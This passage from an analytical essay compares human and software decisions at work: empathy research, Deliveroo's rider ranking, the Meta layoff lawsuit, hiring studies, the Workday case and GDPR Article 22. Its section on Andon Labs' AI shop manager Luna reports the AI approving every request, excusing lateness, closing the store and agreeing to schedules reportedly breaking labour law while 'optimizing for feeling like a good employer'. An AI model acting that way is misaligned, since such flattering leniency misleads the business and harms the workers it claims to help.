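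In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found a broader objection. Their participants disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice made it more acceptable, but the aversion was hard to remove.

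All three studies came out before most people had used a language model, so many participants were probably imagining something like a scoring system. The complaint about context is fair for a system that has only the packer's hourly figures, but it might fade if software read her message and asked a sensible question about her husband's illness. The complaint that machines don't feel is likely to last longer, because Rubin's participants thought less of the same caring words when they believed an AI had written them.

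### Whether simulated empathy is worth having

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University and one of Rubin's co-authors, thinks people are right to care where sympathy comes from. In *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023), she argues that human empathy is valuable partly because it is limited and takes effort. Someone who sits with you for an hour has chosen that over something else, and a chatbot's sympathy involves no such choice. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022) that a doctor's emotional engagement guides what she notices and asks about, and that a system without feelings can't replace it.

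Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom take the other side in *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024). Bloom's position is consistent with his earlier book, *Against Empathy*, because he objects to what sharing other people's pain does to human judgement, and a chatbot can express sympathy without sharing anyone's pain. Wenger and colleagues summarize the case for this side as follows. A chatbot doesn't tire of distressed people or avoid them, it can reach people who have nobody else, and what matters most may be whether the recipient feels cared for.

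Researchers on both sides of the dispute have run the experiments. Perry worked on the label studies, while Inzlicht worked on Ovsyannikova's studies and, with Cameron, on Wenger's. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, which suggests that they disagree mostly about what the results mean.

Participants in Wenger's second study thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, and they felt more heard when a reply seemed effortful. This counts against Perry's claim if it is about how much effort the recipient perceives. But participants may have meant only that the AI's replies were more detailed. Perry's claim is also about effort that somebody really makes, and participants' ratings can't show whether that matters.

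*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy can't depend solely on what the recipient thinks of the empathiser. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doesn't believe it is genuine. That seems right, but it doesn't obviously support the case for chatbot empathy, because the parent really does care. Perry could use the same example to argue that real concern has a value of its own. The reply's more persuasive point is that attitudes towards AI can change. If they do, the label effect may shrink, and anyone who has relied on it will need another argument.

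At work, real effort also matters because it suggests that practical help will follow. If the supervisor gives up his lunch break to hear about the packer's husband, she has some evidence that he will also ring head office on her behalf. Kind words that take no effort are much weaker evidence, whether they come from a model or from a personnel department template. Perry warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI wrote all of them. Condolences that supervisors write themselves would then seem insincere too.

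The case for AI empathy is strongest where the alternative is no empathy at all. If writing to a chatbot helps the packer when she can't sleep at three in the morning, Perry's argument gives her no reason to stop. That case is harder for a company to make when it has a manager on duty who could listen.

### A right decision and one she can accept

The packer's reaction to a machine's decision may not reflect how good the decision is. Suppose a model reads her whole file, gives her three months to recover and shares out the extra work fairly. She may still resent that a machine decided. Now suppose it wrongly dismisses her, but in a letter so considerate that she thanks the company.

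The letter is the more worrying of these, because a worker who has accepted a bad decision is unlikely to appeal. Models that write more compassionately than trained volunteers could lead more workers to accept bad decisions. An employer therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its software decides well. Critics can't rely on workers' dislike of machine decisions to show that the decisions are wrong, since Bigman and Gray's participants disliked them even when they turned out well.

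It still matters whether workers accept a decision, because they have to live with it, and a worker who thinks nobody took her seriously may leave even if she won. Wenger and colleagues recommend respecting people's preferences about where their empathy comes from. A company could do this without changing how it decides. It could let the packer choose whether to explain herself to a person or to software, and pass the same facts to whoever or whatever makes the decision.

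Acceptance can also affect whether the decision is right. If the packer doesn't trust an AI manager with the news of her husband's death, she may not mention it, and a language model would then have no more information about her than a scoring system does. People's unease about asking an AI manager for bereavement leave suggests this could happen. By contrast, Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people told chatbots more about themselves, perhaps because they didn't expect to be judged. But the researchers attribute this partly to anonymity, and the packer would be writing under her own name to a system that may help decide whether she keeps her job.

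## Automated decisions at work that missed a worker's circumstances

Nobody can expect software to allow for the death of the packer's husband if she never mentions it. But employers have also used software that didn't account for circumstances they knew about or could easily have found out. In most of the reported failures, nobody recorded the fact or the rule gave it no role. In others, someone knew the fact and could have acted on it, but gave it too little weight. People who blame a lack of empathy usually mean this kind of indifference.

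### Deliveroo's rider ranking

Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their work sessions through its platform, where an algorithm called Frank set the order in which they could choose. According to Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, the algorithm scored each rider for reliability and participation. Riders with the highest scores chose first, which left those with the lowest little chance of booking a session. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court rules against Deliveroo's rider algorithm, citing discrimination* explains that a rider's score began to fall if they failed to cancel a booked session at least 24 hours ahead.

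Three hypothetical riders have all booked Friday evening. One's daughter develops a fever that afternoon, another joins a strike, and the third decides to watch the football. None of them cancelled by Thursday evening, so all three lose points. The score is accurate in that none of them worked. But the girl's fever is weak evidence of whether her father will turn up next Friday, and the striker was exercising a legal right. If participation depended on how much a rider worked, a low score could also stay low, because riders who can't book sessions can't take part in them.

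In December 2019, three trade unions asked the Bologna tribunal to rule that Deliveroo's rider-ranking algorithm was discriminatory. They argued that it penalised riders for lawful absences, such as those due to a strike, a disability or a child's illness, because it didn't exclude them from its calculation. The tribunal ruled against Deliveroo on 31 December 2020. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Workers’ Rights* (2022) classes the company's conduct as indirect collective discrimination. Indirect discrimination usually means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. IOE's *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company* reports that the tribunal ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicise the decision and pay €50,000 in damages. Deliveroo replied that the ruling concerned an optional booking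 model it no longer used, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

The main fault was that the rule let riders lose points for lawful absences. The system also lacked information about why riders were absent, but collecting it wouldn't have been enough, because a company with a list of strikers could use it against them.

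Empathy probably wouldn't have been a reliable substitute. An empathetic dispatcher might have excused the father at once but still been furious with the striker for leaving customers without their dinner, even though the right to strike doesn't depend on whether anyone sympathises.

An employer can try to fix such a rule by counting only absences without a good excuse. Fortune (2026) describes a points system that the American retailer Target planned to introduce for store and warehouse workers in September 2026. Workers lose a quarter of a point for unexcused lateness of more than eight minutes, one point for missing a shift without a manager's approval, and three for skipping work without telling the boss. This is better than treating every absence alike, but it depends heavily on who grants the excuses. A worker whose mother has a stroke at six in the morning may not think to ring the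 shop, and whether she loses three points may depend on which manager she explains herself to afterwards.

### The Meta layoffs

A similar claim about Meta is in dispute. The company announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six employees sued in a federal court in California on 13 July. They say they had taken protected medical or family leave or asked for disability adjustments, and that Meta's AI tools had counted this against them.

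*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the tools named in the complaint, including an internal language model called Metamate, AI-assisted performance reviews, a dashboard of how much AI each employee used, and productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse movements and messages. The plaintiffs allege that Meta didn't pause these measures for people on leave, and that their scores fell as a result. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* quotes the complaint's claim that many scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave.

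Los Angeles Times' *Meta accused of using AI to pick employees with medical conditions* describes a manager who had received high performance reviews and had taken leave for bereavement, illness and pregnancy in different years. She gave notice of her maternity leave in April and learned weeks later that she would lose her job. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* reports that another woman says she found out two days before giving birth that she would lose hers.

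Meta says people made the decisions. In a declaration to the court, one of its HR directors said that business leaders had used neutral criteria, including past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills. She denied that AI had selected anyone or that leave had affected the decisions.

Both accounts could be partly true. An engineer among the plaintiffs says his ratings fell after he took leave for an injury. If a tool had lowered his rating and a manager had relied on that rating, a person would have chosen him, but his leave would still have counted against him, perhaps without the manager knowing.

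The number of plaintiffs doesn't show that people who took leave were more likely to be laid off. If, hypothetically, 3% of Meta's staff had been on leave, a random selection of 8,000 employees would have included about 240 of them. To show a pattern, the plaintiffs would have to compare the share of leave-takers among laid-off employees with the share in the whole workforce, and account for other differences between the groups.

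On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily block the layoffs. He thought the case raised serious questions, but he didn't find that the plaintiffs were likely to win, because the two sides' declarations conflicted and Meta's account was still untested. He also thought money could later make up for lost pay, shares and health cover. His refusal isn't a finding that Meta's selection was fair.

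The judge treated four plaintiffs with work visas separately because they might have only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, a harm he called "more than speculation". He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July why it had chosen them. A hearing on a longer injunction was due on 24 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Four Visa Workers Say Meta's AI Chose Them for Layoffs* (2026), but the July press reports predate it. Private arbitrators will decide the underlying claims, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. judge won't block Meta from laying off workers*, so the public may never learn what the software contributed.

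A plaintiff with a serious health condition alleges that a manager who knew his circumstances discouraged him from taking leave by warning that Meta would then select him for the layoffs. If this is true, the manager may have been threatening him, or trying to protect him from a system that the manager thought would count an absence against him. Even a manager who cared about him couldn't have made the leave safe without some power over how Meta chose whom to lay off.

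### Dividing by the right number of weeks

If the plaintiffs are right about the scores, part of the remedy is to average a worker's output over only the weeks she worked. Suppose another worker at the packer's warehouse fills 100 crates a week for 16 weeks and then goes on leave for ten. Her average over all 26 weeks is 61.5 crates a week, which could put her near the bottom of a ranking, but her average over the 16 weeks she worked is 100.

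The correction needs only the dates of her leave, which payroll already has. A programmer who had never met her and didn't care about her could make it in an afternoon.

Some measures are harder to correct. If a dashboard shows a person's total AI use, that total stops rising while they are away, so the company first has to convert it into a weekly rate. If the worker had been on leave for 24 of the 26 weeks, her average would come from only two weeks, one of which she might have spent handing over her work. The company should then admit that it has too little data to rank her.

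Now suppose she took the leave because her husband had died. She comes back still grieving and fills 70 crates a week for five weeks. The company can calculate her average in several ways.

| Weeks the company counts | Crates | Weeks | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week, including leave | 1,950 | 31 | 62.9 |
| Every week at work | 1,950 | 21 | 92.9 |
| Only the weeks since her return | 350 | 5 | 70.0 |
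| Only the weeks before her leave | 1,600 | 16 | 100.0 |

The arithmetic is correct in all of these. If the number is supposed to show how she performs at work, it still shouldn't include her leave, because she wasn't supposed to be working then. But she was at work for the last five weeks, and she managed 70. Leaving those weeks out gives 100, but that choice depends on somebody having already decided that the company shouldn't hold her grief against her.

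The choice of average can also give some workers more time than others without anyone intending it. If the company dismisses anyone whose average over all weeks at work falls below 90, she falls below the line in her ninth week back. A newcomer with only four weeks at work before the same loss would fall below it in the third. The company might reasonably give more time to someone who has worked there longer, but it didn't decide to do so here, and newcomers don't get over a death any faster.

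The company might owe her a lower target for three months, lighter shifts or simply patience. As with the packer, that depends on how grief affects people and what her colleagues can take on. The company could write a reduced target into a bereavement policy, and software could then apply it automatically. But the company couldn't tell from the output figures whether the reduction should last three weeks or three months.

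### An AI manager that excused almost everything

A language model can read a worker's explanation, so an AI manager should be able to do better than Deliveroo's ranking. The best-documented example is Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. Its mistakes were mostly of the opposite kind.

Luna wrote a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's memory. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that one employee started arriving late almost every day and once, while working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day the employee promised to arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

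In the exchanges Mint quotes, Luna never asks why the employee is late. A sick parent, an unreliable bus and a habit of staying up late would each need a different response. Luna had also interviewed applicants in 5-to-15-minute calls with its camera off, so it probably had little information about its employees' lives.

It was equally generous with time off. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that it granted days off even when the shop had to close. *The Leniency Was the Leash*, a second-hand account by LobsterBlog (2026), reports that Luna and Mona, the AI manager of the lab's café in Stockholm, approved every request for time off, including seven made less than 48 hours ahead that left the store closed, and excused all 27 late arrivals. These figures deserve caution, but if they are right, the approvals are poor evidence of sensitivity to anyone's circumstances,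 because an employee with concert tickets would have received the same answer as one with a funeral to attend.

Granting an employee's request can also be bad for the employee. One asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. LobsterBlog says this broke California labour law, while The Hustle says only that Luna nearly broke labour laws. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". This describes the mistake well, but it doesn't show that Luna would avoid it next time.

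In the dismissal case, Luna found the attendance policy after the lab told it to look for the handbook. It proposed a verbal warning, partly because no earlier formal step was on file, which was a sensible point about fairness. According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), a staff member then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already happened offline, before asking the leading question. Luna had no record of those conversations, and they were a good reason to reconsider, whatever effect the question had. Accounts also conflict on what the employee had been told, since The Next Web says that Luna had been issuing progressive warnings for months.

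News Anyway reports that Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, defended the dismissal by pointing to the shop's clearly stated policy. But the policy counted only unexcused late arrivals, and Luna had been excusing them. An employee who is told "no problem at all" has some reason to believe that the late arrival won't count. Before counting any more late arrivals, a fair manager would have made clear that they would no longer be excused. The lab's staff may have given this important warning in the offline conversations, but Luna had failed to give it.

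Luna could also be abrupt. When the employee wrote that they were "heading out to the store, back soon", it answered, "STOP, please do not leave", and added, "Whatever it is, it is not worth leaving the store open". The employee's message sounds like an errand, and leaving an open shop unattended is serious, but "whatever it is" would also cover a call from a hospital. Luna told the employee to come back before offering to help with whatever they needed. It then recorded the incident as further support for the dismissal, which the lab had already approved.

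Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought it best to dismiss the employee in a conversation, so a person did it. Luna therefore took some account of how the employee would hear the news, but this is also standard advice in management books, and a model could repeat it without considering this employee.

The lab replayed the case with other models. The most advanced would have reached the same verdict and weaker ones would have hesitated more, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). LobsterBlog reports that when the interests of staff and business conflicted, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. If these figures are accurate, a worker's prospects could depend on which model the employer bought. Petersson warns that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, so Luna's leniency is a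 poor guide to how its successors will behave.

This was one dismissal at one experimental shop, where the lab guarantees workers' pay. Still, Luna seems to have had no settled practice of asking for explanations or deciding how much weight to give them.

### Which failures better data or rules would cure

Preventing some failures takes only a correct record and someone with the power to stop the process. The Conversation describes an older case in which a man named Diallo lost his job because a previous manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system, and automated systems then carried out the dismissal. His managers couldn't explain what had happened or overrule it, so any sympathy they had couldn't help him. Either a correct entry or a way to cancel the process would have saved his job.

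Excluding lawful absences would have addressed the unions' main complaint about Deliveroo, and pausing scores during leave would address much of the Meta plaintiffs' complaint if their account is right. But an exemption for illness usually requires workers to report their illness, and someone may have good reasons not to tell an employer about a miscarriage or a psychiatric appointment. A company could instead allow everyone a few late cancellations a year without asking why. This protects workers' privacy, but it gives the man watching football as many cancellations as the father of the sick child, and a few won't be enough for someone who is ill every month.

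A reliable memory would have kept the handbook available to Luna. A rule could also have required Luna to ask for a reason and to tell the employee whether each late arrival counted. But Luna would still have had to respond sensibly to the answer. If the employee had been taking his father to dialysis three mornings a week, the best response might have been to start his shift later on those days, rather than to excuse the lateness or issue a warning. Software can reach that solution only if it has the authority to change the rota and identifies that option.

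Empathy may have been missing earlier, among the people who designed these systems. If Deliveroo's engineers had used cognitive empathy to imagine being a parent with a feverish child at five in the afternoon, they might have noticed the problem with the 24-hour rule. They could also have found it by asking riders or reading employment law, as the unions' lawyers presumably did. Or the company may have known about the problem and kept the rule because it was convenient, not because it had failed to imagine the effects.

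These cases probably make data and rules look more effective than they are. Disputes over strikes, illness and parental leave reach the courts because the law already lists these as protected reasons, and a programmer can copy the list. A rider who missed a shift because his closest friend had died might have had no legal claim, and his lost points would probably never have made the news.

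## Whether managers decide better than machines

Deliveroo's ranking treated a father with a sick child the same as a man who stayed at home to watch football. This counts against using such software only if a human dispatcher would have done better. Most workplace evidence comparing people with machines is about hiring, where an employer can check how long recruits stayed and how well they worked.

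### Formulas and experts

Suppose 50 people apply to be a supervisor at the packer's warehouse, and the company has a test score, an interview rating and a work history for each. An expert could read each file and form an overall impression, or a formula could add up the scores, using the same weights for every applicant.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies in which both formulas and experts made predictions about workers or students. Formulas made predictions about 2,263 workers and experts about 2,027. The experts generally had all the information the formulas used, and often more. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

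| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |

These are averages over a modest number of studies, some from the 1940s. The formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues used their strictest estimate of how well a formula would predict for new applicants. In one sample of 38 students, faculty members predicted better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54. But on average, the experts didn't outperform the formulas for any outcome.

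Experts seem to predict less well than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. They give a lot of weight to work history for one applicant and to the interview for the next. Changing the weights would help if experts were spotting something special about each person, but Kuncel and colleagues report that such insights usually add little or nothing. Researchers have worked out the average weights an expert uses and applied them to every case. The resulting formula usually predicts better than the expert it is based on.

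The formulas still depended on people, because many of the scores were ratings people gave in interviews and exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. At the warehouse, that would mean that a supervisor asks the packer what has happened and a formula determines how much it counts.

### Managers who overrule a test

Employers might hope to do better still by showing managers a score and letting them overrule it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that did this. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and recruits typically stayed about three months. Applicants took an online test of skills and personality, and hiring managers saw a green, yellow or red score.

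Recruits hired after a site introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, once the researchers allowed for differences between sites and over time. But this compares managers who had a test with managers who didn't, so it can't show that the test would have done better alone.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who overruled it most should have hired people who stayed longer. Instead, their recruits left sooner. The researchers also found no sign that these recruits worked faster in the firms that recorded output per hour.

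Nobody assigned managers at random to follow or ignore the test, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by comparing managers at the same site who had similar applicants.

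Their definition of bias matters for the packer. In their model, a manager's satisfaction with a recruit is (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *a* is the recruit's value to the firm, *b* is anything else about the recruit that appeals to the manager, and *k* is the weight he gives to *b*. A manager is unbiased if his *k* is zero. By this definition, a manager who hires a widow because she badly needs the money, knowing that she may not stay long, is biased, and his mercy counts as a mistake. The definition is still sensible for a firm that wants to reduce turnover.

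### An AI interviewer

The hiring test was a scoring system, whereas Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a voice agent built on a language model. Between March and June 2025, a recruitment firm in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with the AI and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 could choose between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to offer a job.

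For every 1,000 applicants assigned to the AI, about 97 received an offer, 66 started work and 54 were still there a month later. For every 1,000 assigned to a recruiter, the figures were 87, 56 and 46. In a survey, 61% of the firm's own recruiters predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and only 13% predicted that its recruits would be more likely to stay.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews. But there are other possible explanations. AI interviews happened much sooner, which may have stopped some applicants from going to a competitor. Recruiters also marked their own interviews but not each other's, so they may have been harsher on people they had spoken to.

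Among the minority of applicants who answered a survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. When applicants were offered a choice, 78% of those who made one chose the AI. But about 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems. In *Better Together* (2025), a separate study of AI interviews that took 30 to 40 minutes, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an interview completed it.

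In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. But the experiment covered only one firm, one country and one kind of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, also points out. Jabarian says voice AI is currently best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* After the experiment, he became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm.

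In this experiment, the machine collected the information and people combined it, which is the reverse of what Kuncel and colleagues' findings suggest. The result is good evidence that a machine can ask useful questions in a structured interview, but it provides little evidence on whether a machine should make the decision.

### Unfairness without bias

Managers who aren't prejudiced can still treat workers unfairly if they judge the same case differently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted scatter between judgements that ought to agree, and "bias" to mean an average error in one direction.

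Suppose three widows at the warehouse each need eight weeks on a lower target before they can pack at their old speed. They work different shifts, and their managers allow them four, eight and twelve weeks. The average is eight, which is right, and none of the managers is biased against widows. But the first widow loses her job because of the shift she works, and the third widow's colleagues do extra work for four weeks longer than they need to.

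A common way to measure total error is to square each mistake and take the average, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. The managers are wrong by four, zero and four weeks, so their total error is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3, or about 10.7, all of it noise. If software gives every widow six weeks, it is always wrong by two weeks, so its total error is 4, all of it bias.

By this measure the software is much better than the managers, but it dismisses all three widows, while the managers dismiss only one. The measure treats two weeks too few as no worse than two weeks too many, which is a poor assumption when two weeks too few means someone loses her job. Consistency makes a bad rule harder to escape, though it also makes a good rule fairer, and the software would be better than the managers if somebody set it to eight weeks.

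Some noise comes from feeling, since a manager may be merciful only to workers he likes, and some comes from how strict each manager is in general. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters differed a good deal in how often they made offers, though regional differences may explain part of this. Recruiters who made many offers after human interviews also tended to make many after AI interviews (the correlation was 0.87), so having a machine ask the questions didn't remove the differences between generous and strict recruiters.

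Software doesn't always remove noise either. A scoring system normally gives the same result for the same data, but a language model may not. Libert and colleagues found that rewording a case could reverse a model's decision.

### Whom screening software turns away

The hiring studies mostly report averages, which can hide serious unfairness to particular groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a partly automated public employment service. The audit covered about 497,000 records matching candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Groups appeared to fare equally overall, but there were disparities by salary, by age and among people with particular combinations of characteristics.

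For example, suppose a system chooses from 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is over 45. It might put forward 50 men and 50 women, but include 25 older men and only 10 older women. An auditor who compared only men with women would miss this difference.

The review notes that the audit can't separate the effects of the software from those of the people who worked with it. The audit also lacked information on some candidates' qualifications and on what happened to them later. It isn't evidence about language models as such. An auditor could test a language model by sending it the same CV many times under different names, or with and without a gap in employment. This is worth doing because Cheung and colleagues reported that the models tend to amplify some human biases. But to find out whether the model was worse than a recruiter, the auditor would have to send recruiters the same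 CVs.

The best-known legal dispute over screening software, *Mobley v. Workday*, hasn't yet produced that kind of comparison. Workday's personnel software processed almost a million job applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through such systems and got none of them. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that he began to suspect a machine when a rejection arrived at that hour on a weekend. The timing suggests that software sent the email, but it doesn't show who or what made the decision, or why.

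Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which allege that the software disadvantaged certain groups, whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2024 she allowed the argument that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim, and The National Law Review's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* gives the deadline as 7 March 2026.

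Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she largely refused to dismiss an amended version of the lawsuit. One surviving claim is that the software filters people out using indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, this could affect people with disabilities or illnesses. It could presumably also affect a woman who gave up work for a year to nurse her husband.

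More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says employers make the decisions and there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

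If that last claim is right, it weakens the case that the AI caused the rejections. But the plaintiffs' accounts are a poor way to compare rejection rates, because people who were hired have no reason to sue. The judge is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. A ruling that it did wouldn't show that recruiters reading the same applications would have been fairer.

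### The same mistake at many employers

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than the average recruiter, its mistakes may do more harm to the people they affect. Suppose an applicant is well qualified for ten similar jobs, and each employer has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on the same system, there is a 30% chance that it misjudges her CV and they all reject her.

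The average number of wrong rejections is three in both cases. But when the mistakes are independent, she will almost certainly get an offer from someone. The same noise that was unfair to the widow on the wrong shift gives this applicant more than one chance. When employers share a system, its mistakes fall on the same people, who may never find out why they are rejected everywhere.

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Workday says that two companies built the disputed features using different training data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. If so, one employer's system may accept an applicant whom another's rejects. Human recruiters' mistakes aren't fully independent either. If most recruiters distrust gaps in a CV, an applicant with one may be turned down ten times even when no software is involved.

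The same problem could arise with dismissals. A harsh manager affects one shift, and a packer can sometimes move to another. If every warehouse in the area bought software that allowed six weeks for bereavement, moving to another warehouse would not help her. But one correction to the software could help workers at all of them, whereas harsh managers would have to be persuaded one by one.

### Mercy and exceptional cases

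No published study appears to have compared managers' and machines' decisions on the same cases of discipline, dismissal or leave. The hiring studies measure offers, performance or how long people stay, so they don't show whether managers or machines are better at deciding when to be merciful.

Perhaps the nearest comparison is with judges deciding whether to detain people before trial. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which algorithms outperformed judges at this. But that research also mainly tests predictions of what defendants will do if released.

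The packer's case does involve a prediction, since it matters whether her output will recover. A formula might predict this better than her supervisor, if the company had records of enough bereaved workers. But even if it correctly predicted that she would never again pack more than 85 parcels an hour, the company would still have to decide whether her six good years had earned her the right to keep her job at that rate, and how much extra work it could fairly ask of her colleagues. Retention and output figures cannot show whether a manager or a machine would decide these questions better.

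Formulas can also fail in exceptional cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work in the 1950s inspired much of the research on formulas and experts, imagined a formula that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. A bereavement is a bit like the broken leg, because it makes the packer's recent figures a poor guide to her future ones.

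The hiring studies suggest that people see exceptions too often. Managers thought they had good reasons to overrule the test, and the people they hired left sooner. But a manager could be worse than a formula on average and still be better in the truly exceptional cases, which are too rare to change the average much. The voice AI experiment didn't test how a language model would decide such cases, since people made the decisions.

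Employers would also struggle to find the missing evidence in their own records. A firm that hires the wrong person finds out when he leaves, but if the warehouse dismisses the packer, nobody finds out whether she would have been back at 100 parcels an hour by the summer. A manager who dismisses people too soon may therefore go on thinking he judges them well.

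## Requiring a person to decide, in law and in practice

Many people prefer a middle position between managers and machines, in which software provides information and a person makes the decision. At the warehouse, software would show that the packer has averaged 70 parcels an hour for five weeks, and a manager would decide what to do about it. Tussyadiah gives roughly this advice on dismissal, and most laws on dismissal by software take the same approach.

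One reason to require a person to decide is that a manager can find out things nobody recorded, such as the death of the packer's husband. Another is that the packer may have a claim to be heard by someone who can understand her. People also want somebody to answer for the decision afterwards, which software can't do.

These are good reasons to want a person involved, but they assume the person reviews the case. A manager who approves a flag without opening the file learns nothing new, hears from nobody and can explain very little when the packer asks why she lost her job. So the value of the middle position depends on how thorough a review the law or the company requires.

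### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Dismissal clearly meets that test. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Even when an employer relies on consent or a contract, the worker can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

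That is close to a right to a hearing, but it applies only to solely automated decisions. If a manager took a real part in the dismissal, Article 22 gives the packer no right to put her side, although national employment law may. A manager who does just enough to count as involved could therefore leave the packer worse off than if no one had been involved.

A lot therefore depends on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice blocked one way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided who got a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores packers might be making the decision if warehouses nearly always follow its scores.

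British law has moved away from the EU's wording since Brexit. The test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows that anyone applying it must consider how much the decision relied on profiling.

### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human review at Uber was real or a formality. Uber had accused drivers from Britain and Portugal of fraud and closed their accounts. The company said its software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that a specialist team then investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

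The appeal court held that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't said what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody on the team had spoken to the drivers. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, which entitled the drivers to an explanation of how Uber had reached them. It didn't rule on whether the drivers had cheated.

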